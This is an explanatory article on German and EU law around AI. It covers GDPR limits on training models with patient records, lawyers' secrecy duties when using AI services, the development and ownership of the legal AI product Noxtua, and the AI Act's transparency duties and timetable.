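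The last part of Kaulartz's contribution covers the legal basis for training, including a change of purpose. The hospital collected the records to treat patients, and training a model is a different purpose. Without consent or a specific statute, the hospital must test under the GDPR whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering factors such as the link between them, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for patients. Processing health data also requires one of the special justifications in Article 9. Calling the finished model anonymous does not remove these requirements, because the hospital must process the records to train it.

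### The regulators' answers

In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority said that large language models do not store personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the GDPR. In its view, a model holds fragments of text and the mathematical relations between them, and attacks that extract training data may take disproportionate effort. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. It added that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

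The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious in an opinion of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining someone's data from it, whether by direct extraction or through questions, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a model still contains personal data, unlawful training can also affect whether its later use is lawful.

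The Board's approach is more convincing. Hamburg relies heavily on the form in which a model stores what it has learned, but a computer can restore a face from a compressed photograph even though the bytes don't look like one. Hamburg's rule is easy to apply, however, whereas under the Board's test a hospital needs evidence that its model resists extraction, and better attacks may later undermine that evidence.

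Two court decisions from 2025 complicate matters further. In September the European Court of Justice held that data stripped of names may be personal data for one party but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The same weights could be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for a company that buys the model. In November the Munich Regional Court ruled on a copyright case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics a model had memorized, and that users could retrieve with simple prompts, were reproduced in the model itself. Copyright law uses a different test from the GDPR, but the finding weakens the argument that weights never contain their training data.

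A company in 2026 therefore cannot rely on a general rule about whether models are anonymous. The hospital's one-weight model would easily pass the Board's test if it were trained on data from thousands of patients, but a language model trained on doctors' letters might fail because of a single rare case.

### The second edition

The first edition appeared more than two years before ChatGPT. In its successor, *Rechtshandbuch Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kaulartz and Merkle-Rosson, 2026), which has a shorter title, Marieke Merkle-Rosson replaces Braegelmann as co-editor. The online shop wom.de lists it as a 1,100-page C.H. Beck hardback with a release date of 24 May 2026, though that date alone does not confirm that the book has come out. At the listed length, it would be roughly 50% longer than the first edition, whose last contribution starts on page 670.

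According to the shop's description, the new edition covers large language models and generative AI in depth, takes account of the AI Act, and includes product safety and practical aids for common situations. The bookseller Schweitzer's description of the *Rechtshandbuch Künstliche Intelligenz* calls the aids contract templates and lists financial supervision, which the shop's description does not mention. Both descriptions start with the technical basics, as the first edition did.

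## Noxtua and advice on the EU AI Act

CMS and the Berlin company Xayn launched Noxtua, a legal AI product, in 2024, and Kaulartz has publicly promoted it since. Its main selling point is that lawyers can use it on confidential client files, which they may not upload to just any AI service. Noxtua's majority owner is C.H. Beck, which also publishes Kaulartz's handbooks.

### Why lawyers cannot use just any AI service

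A company's lawyer may want an AI service to summarize a 90-page draft contract for the sale of a factory. The planned sale is secret, and the draft states the price and lists the salaries of 80 employees. If she uploads the draft, the operator of the service receives a copy.

Under section 203 of the Criminal Code, a lawyer who reveals a client's secret without authority faces up to a year in prison or a fine. Since 2017 the section has allowed lawyers to share secrets with outside service providers as far as the service requires. A provider who passes a secret on commits an offence, and so does the lawyer if she did not bind the provider to secrecy.

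Section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act sets further conditions. The lawyer must:

- choose the provider carefully, and stop using it if it no longer keeps to the rules
- sign a contract that binds the provider to secrecy, warns it of the criminal penalties and settles whether it may use subcontractors
- make sure, if the provider works from abroad, that secrets generally enjoy comparable protection there
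- obtain the client's consent if the service directly serves one particular case.

The last condition covers a translator who works on a single lawsuit, for example. A firm-wide AI subscription normally falls outside it.

The GDPR also applies, but only to personal data. It covers the salary list but not the price of the factory, so the lawyer needs a data processing contract with the operator for the list. Deleting the employees' names would solve much of the GDPR problem, but the planned sale would still be a secret under section 203.

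A free chatbot fails these conditions if its operator may read the conversations or train on them. A business service with the right contract can meet them, even if it runs on a general-purpose model. It is disputed whether American providers qualify, because US authorities can order them to hand over data they store in Europe. This is why Noxtua's makers call it "sovereign". The company told TNW that it hosts its models in European data centers owned by European cloud providers (*Lawtech startup Noxtua upgrades 'sovereign legal AI' amid 'volatile' geopolitics*, 2025).

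### How CMS and Xayn built Noxtua

Leif-Nissen Lundbæk and Michael Huth founded Xayn in 2017, after researching privacy-protecting AI at Oxford and Imperial College London. Its first product was a search engine. Kaulartz had a professional connection with Huth well before the launch, through Huth's chapter in the 2020 handbook.

CMS and Xayn presented Noxtua on 28 February 2024. According to CMS's *Launch of the European Legal AI "Noxtua"* (2024), its language model learned from legal texts that experts had labelled. An expert might, for instance, mark a contract clause as a limit on liability. Users could ask questions about a document, check it against company guidelines, rewrite passages or request a summary. A lawyer handling a factory sale could ask which clauses allow the buyer to withdraw. At launch, Noxtua focused on German and English, and automated contract review was still to come.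 Customers could run the system on their own computers or in a European cloud.

CMS says it contributed legal expertise and, because it also makes legal software, development experience. The announcement does not specify who labelled the texts, how many there were or whether CMS lawyers wrote any of the code. It also states that the training reduces hallucinations (invented answers) "to a minimum", but gives no error rate.

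Kaulartz said CMS had developed a legal AI with Xayn because none had until then met the firm's strict requirements for performance, reliability and data protection. The claim about data protection is easy to believe, given the secrecy rules. The claims about performance and reliability are harder to assess because the announcement does not name the products CMS had considered or explain how they had fallen short.

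Xayn called Kaulartz a "Co-Initiator of Noxtua" in press material from November 2024, and CMS has used the same term for the firm as a whole. The title suggests he helped start the project but does not specify his day-to-day role.

### Research and the move to C.H. Beck

Noxtua's first version worked mainly on documents that users supplied. Noxtua Research, which Xayn launched on 20 November 2024, added a search for statutes and decisions by courts and public authorities. Tools of this kind usually convert the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They then pick the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's, and a language model uses those texts to write an answer with references.

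Xayn built the search model with the American company Voyage AI and the German legal database dejure.org. Noxtua (2024) reports that it beat OpenAI's best search model "by a factor of 2" on legal texts. That number is of little use to a buyer without the names of the tests or the measure. Even when the search model finds the right judgment, the language model can still misread it.

In the same announcement, Kaulartz said that lawyers "cannot use off-the-shelf AI but need specialized tools", and that his own experience with Noxtua Research had been very positive. The first claim overstates the law, because Section 43e regulates the lawyer's choice of provider and the contract with it, but doesn't require a specialized model. He may have been right about quality in 2024, but general-purpose models have since become much more capable, so the claim needs fresh evidence.

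Noxtua's claim that the product meets the requirements of sections 203 and 43e also needs some care, because those duties fall on the lawyer, though the product can make them easier to fulfil. In its *Security notice* for the later Beck-Noxtua version, Noxtua promises not to train models on users' data and to process the data only on servers of European partners, such as Deutsche Telekom and IONOS. But a law firm that buys the product still has to sign the secrecy agreement and act if the provider breaks it.

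In April 2025 the company raised about €80.7 million and renamed itself after its product. C.H. Beck led the round, and the other new investors included CMS, the law firm Dentons and the computing company Northern Data. Artificial Lawyer's *CMS + Dentons Join €80m Investment into 'Europe's Sovereign Legal AI'* (2025) noted that the company was not yet giving much detail about the tasks its AI could do.

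C.H. Beck also brought its legal database, beck-online. CMS's *C.H.Beck becomes leading investor in legal AI Noxtua* (2025) puts the database at more than 55 million documents, including commentaries, which explain statutes section by section. German lawyers and judges rely on them heavily. Anyone can read the statutes and many judgments online for free, but the commentaries cost money, and even a competitor with a better model needs a license to use them.

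The joint product, Beck-Noxtua, came out on 26 November 2025. Noxtua says it now uses all current C.H. Beck content on beck-online. A more recent release, Noxtua 5, also maps the relationships between legal documents. In an interview with Herdeanu in *New Worlds in Legal AI*, Clemens Hufeld, who is responsible for the company's legal data, called these maps digital twins of entire legal systems.

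### CMS sells its shares

C.H. Beck took majority control of Noxtua in September 2026. *In eigener Sache* (2026), published by C.H. Beck's own beck-aktuell, puts the investment at more than €100 million, the publisher's largest to date. The Austrian legal publisher MANZ bought a minority stake. CMS and Dentons sold their shares in the same round (Karpmyr, 2026, *Byråerna sålde sin andel i legal tech-bolagets senaste runda*), so some of the money may have gone to them instead of the company.

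Speaking for CMS about the sale, Kaulartz told the British outlet Non-Billable that the firm had always seen the investment as strategic and as one that could eventually lead to an exit. He also said CMS had more Noxtua users than any other law firm in Germany. *Storbyråer säljer AI-innehav* (Colliander, 2026) reports that neither CMS nor Dentons disclosed what it had paid or received. The article calls CMS an early investor, but the firm's April 2025 announcement lists it among the new ones. CMS had supported the project from the start but probably held shares for only about a year and a half.

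LawFuel's *Noxtua Raises €100M as Legal Publishers Take Control* (2026) points out that backing a single vendor becomes awkward for a law firm when rival vendors develop better products. CMS had a further difficulty because Kaulartz's team also advises clients on AI contracts. A client choosing between Noxtua and a competitor would want to know that CMS owned part of Noxtua. The sale removes that conflict and makes it easier for CMS to switch products.

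Kaulartz is an interested party when he talks about Noxtua. His firm helped develop it, uses it widely and has advised the company that makes it. That company's new majority owner publishes his books. In a testimonial on Noxtua's website, he says that lawyers "finally" have an AI that combines legal competency with legal compliance. He probably knows the product better than most reviewers, but buyers have reason to treat his praise as a recommendation from one of its makers.

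### How good is it?

Independent evidence about Noxtua's accuracy is hard to find. Noxtua's own *Quality control for Legal AI* argues that buyers should not accept a promise of "highly precise legal answers", just as they should not accept a car dealer's word that a model is safe, and recommends standardized tests. A useful test would put the same German legal questions to Noxtua and its competitors, and have lawyers check every reference without knowing which product produced which answer.

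Such tests are needed even for tools that retrieve their sources. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested American research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in roughly 17 to 33 per cent of answers. Those products have changed since, and the figures cannot be applied to Noxtua, but they show why a link to a real judgment is not enough to make an answer reliable.

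Noxtua's many certificates do not cover whether its answers are correct. ISO 27001, for example, concerns the management of information security, which is relevant to the secrecy rules. Another certificate, KAIND, does concern the product's robustness and usability. It comes from Transforming.Legal, a consultancy that has since become a partner and helps clients adopt Noxtua. Noxtua describes the partnership as non-exclusive and revenue-neutral, but a certificate from a company without such ties would carry more weight.

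The German Federal Bar (BRAK) includes Beck-Noxtua in an overview of important tools in *KI in der juristischen Praxis* (2026), together with Libra and the American product Harvey. The overview names Beck-Noxtua's high-quality data and focus on German-speaking jurisdictions as strengths, but reports no test results.

Noxtua is commercially established but much smaller than its best-known competitors. Colliander reports more than 30,000 users and about 100 employees. Harvey recently raised $550 million at a valuation of $15.6 billion, and investors valued the Swedish company Legora at $5.55 billion in March 2026. Noxtua is relying on exclusive legal content, which seems sensible because it cannot outspend these competitors.

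### Transparency under the AI Act

Noxtua interacts with users and generates text, so its operator also has to deal with the AI Act's Article 50 transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. CMS published an article on these duties with practical examples, but Kaulartz's involvement in it is unconfirmed. The article also appears on CMS's Belgian website, so it is better read as guidance from the international group than as his personal view.

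Article 50 divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and makes it available under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. In one of CMS's examples, a chatbot answers customer queries. If a retailer buys the chatbot from a software company, the software company is the provider and must design it to tell customers they are dealing with an AI. If the retailer commissions its own chatbot and runs it under its own brand, the retailer is the provider.

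CMS recommends a notice at the start of the conversation, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", together with a visible icon. This is a little stricter than necessary. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 do not prescribe a format, and that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. A line hidden in the terms and conditions does not meet the requirement. The duty to give notice does not apply if the AI only suggests a reply and a human employee gives the final answer.

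In another example, a company publishes an AI-generated summary of a corporate report on its investor relations page. The company is the deployer. CMS treats the summary as text that informs the public on a matter of public interest, so the company must disclose, by the time a reader first sees it, that an AI wrote it.

The company can leave out the disclosure if a human has genuinely reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. An employee who compares the summary with the report, corrects a wrong profit figure and has the power to stop publication would meet the review requirement. CMS stresses that purely formal checks don't count, so clicking "approve" on twenty summaries without reading them would not be enough. Keeping a record of the corrections is wise because the finished text won't show whether anyone read it carefully.

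Even when a human has reviewed the text, the provider of the AI system must make its output detectable as AI-generated through a machine-readable marking, unless a separate exception applies, such as the one for spell-checking and other standard editing. The review exception covers only text, so an advertiser must label a realistic synthetic image of an influencer even if people have reviewed and approved it.

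The deployer's duty will rarely matter to a lawyer using Noxtua, because a contract drafted for a client does not inform the public. An AI-written article on the firm's website about a new statute might do so, and would then need either a label or a proper review. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The current timetable

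Kaulartz gave his 2024 talks on the AI Act before the Digital Omnibus amended it. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026), delayed parts of the Act. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for these duties, which are the last two in this table.

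| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and justice |
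| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law |

The justice category includes AI that helps courts research and apply the law, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. The arbitration software Kaulartz discussed in 2019 would therefore probably count as high-risk. The category could also cover a court's use of Noxtua to research a judgment, but it does not cover a law firm's use of Noxtua to prepare its own side of a case.
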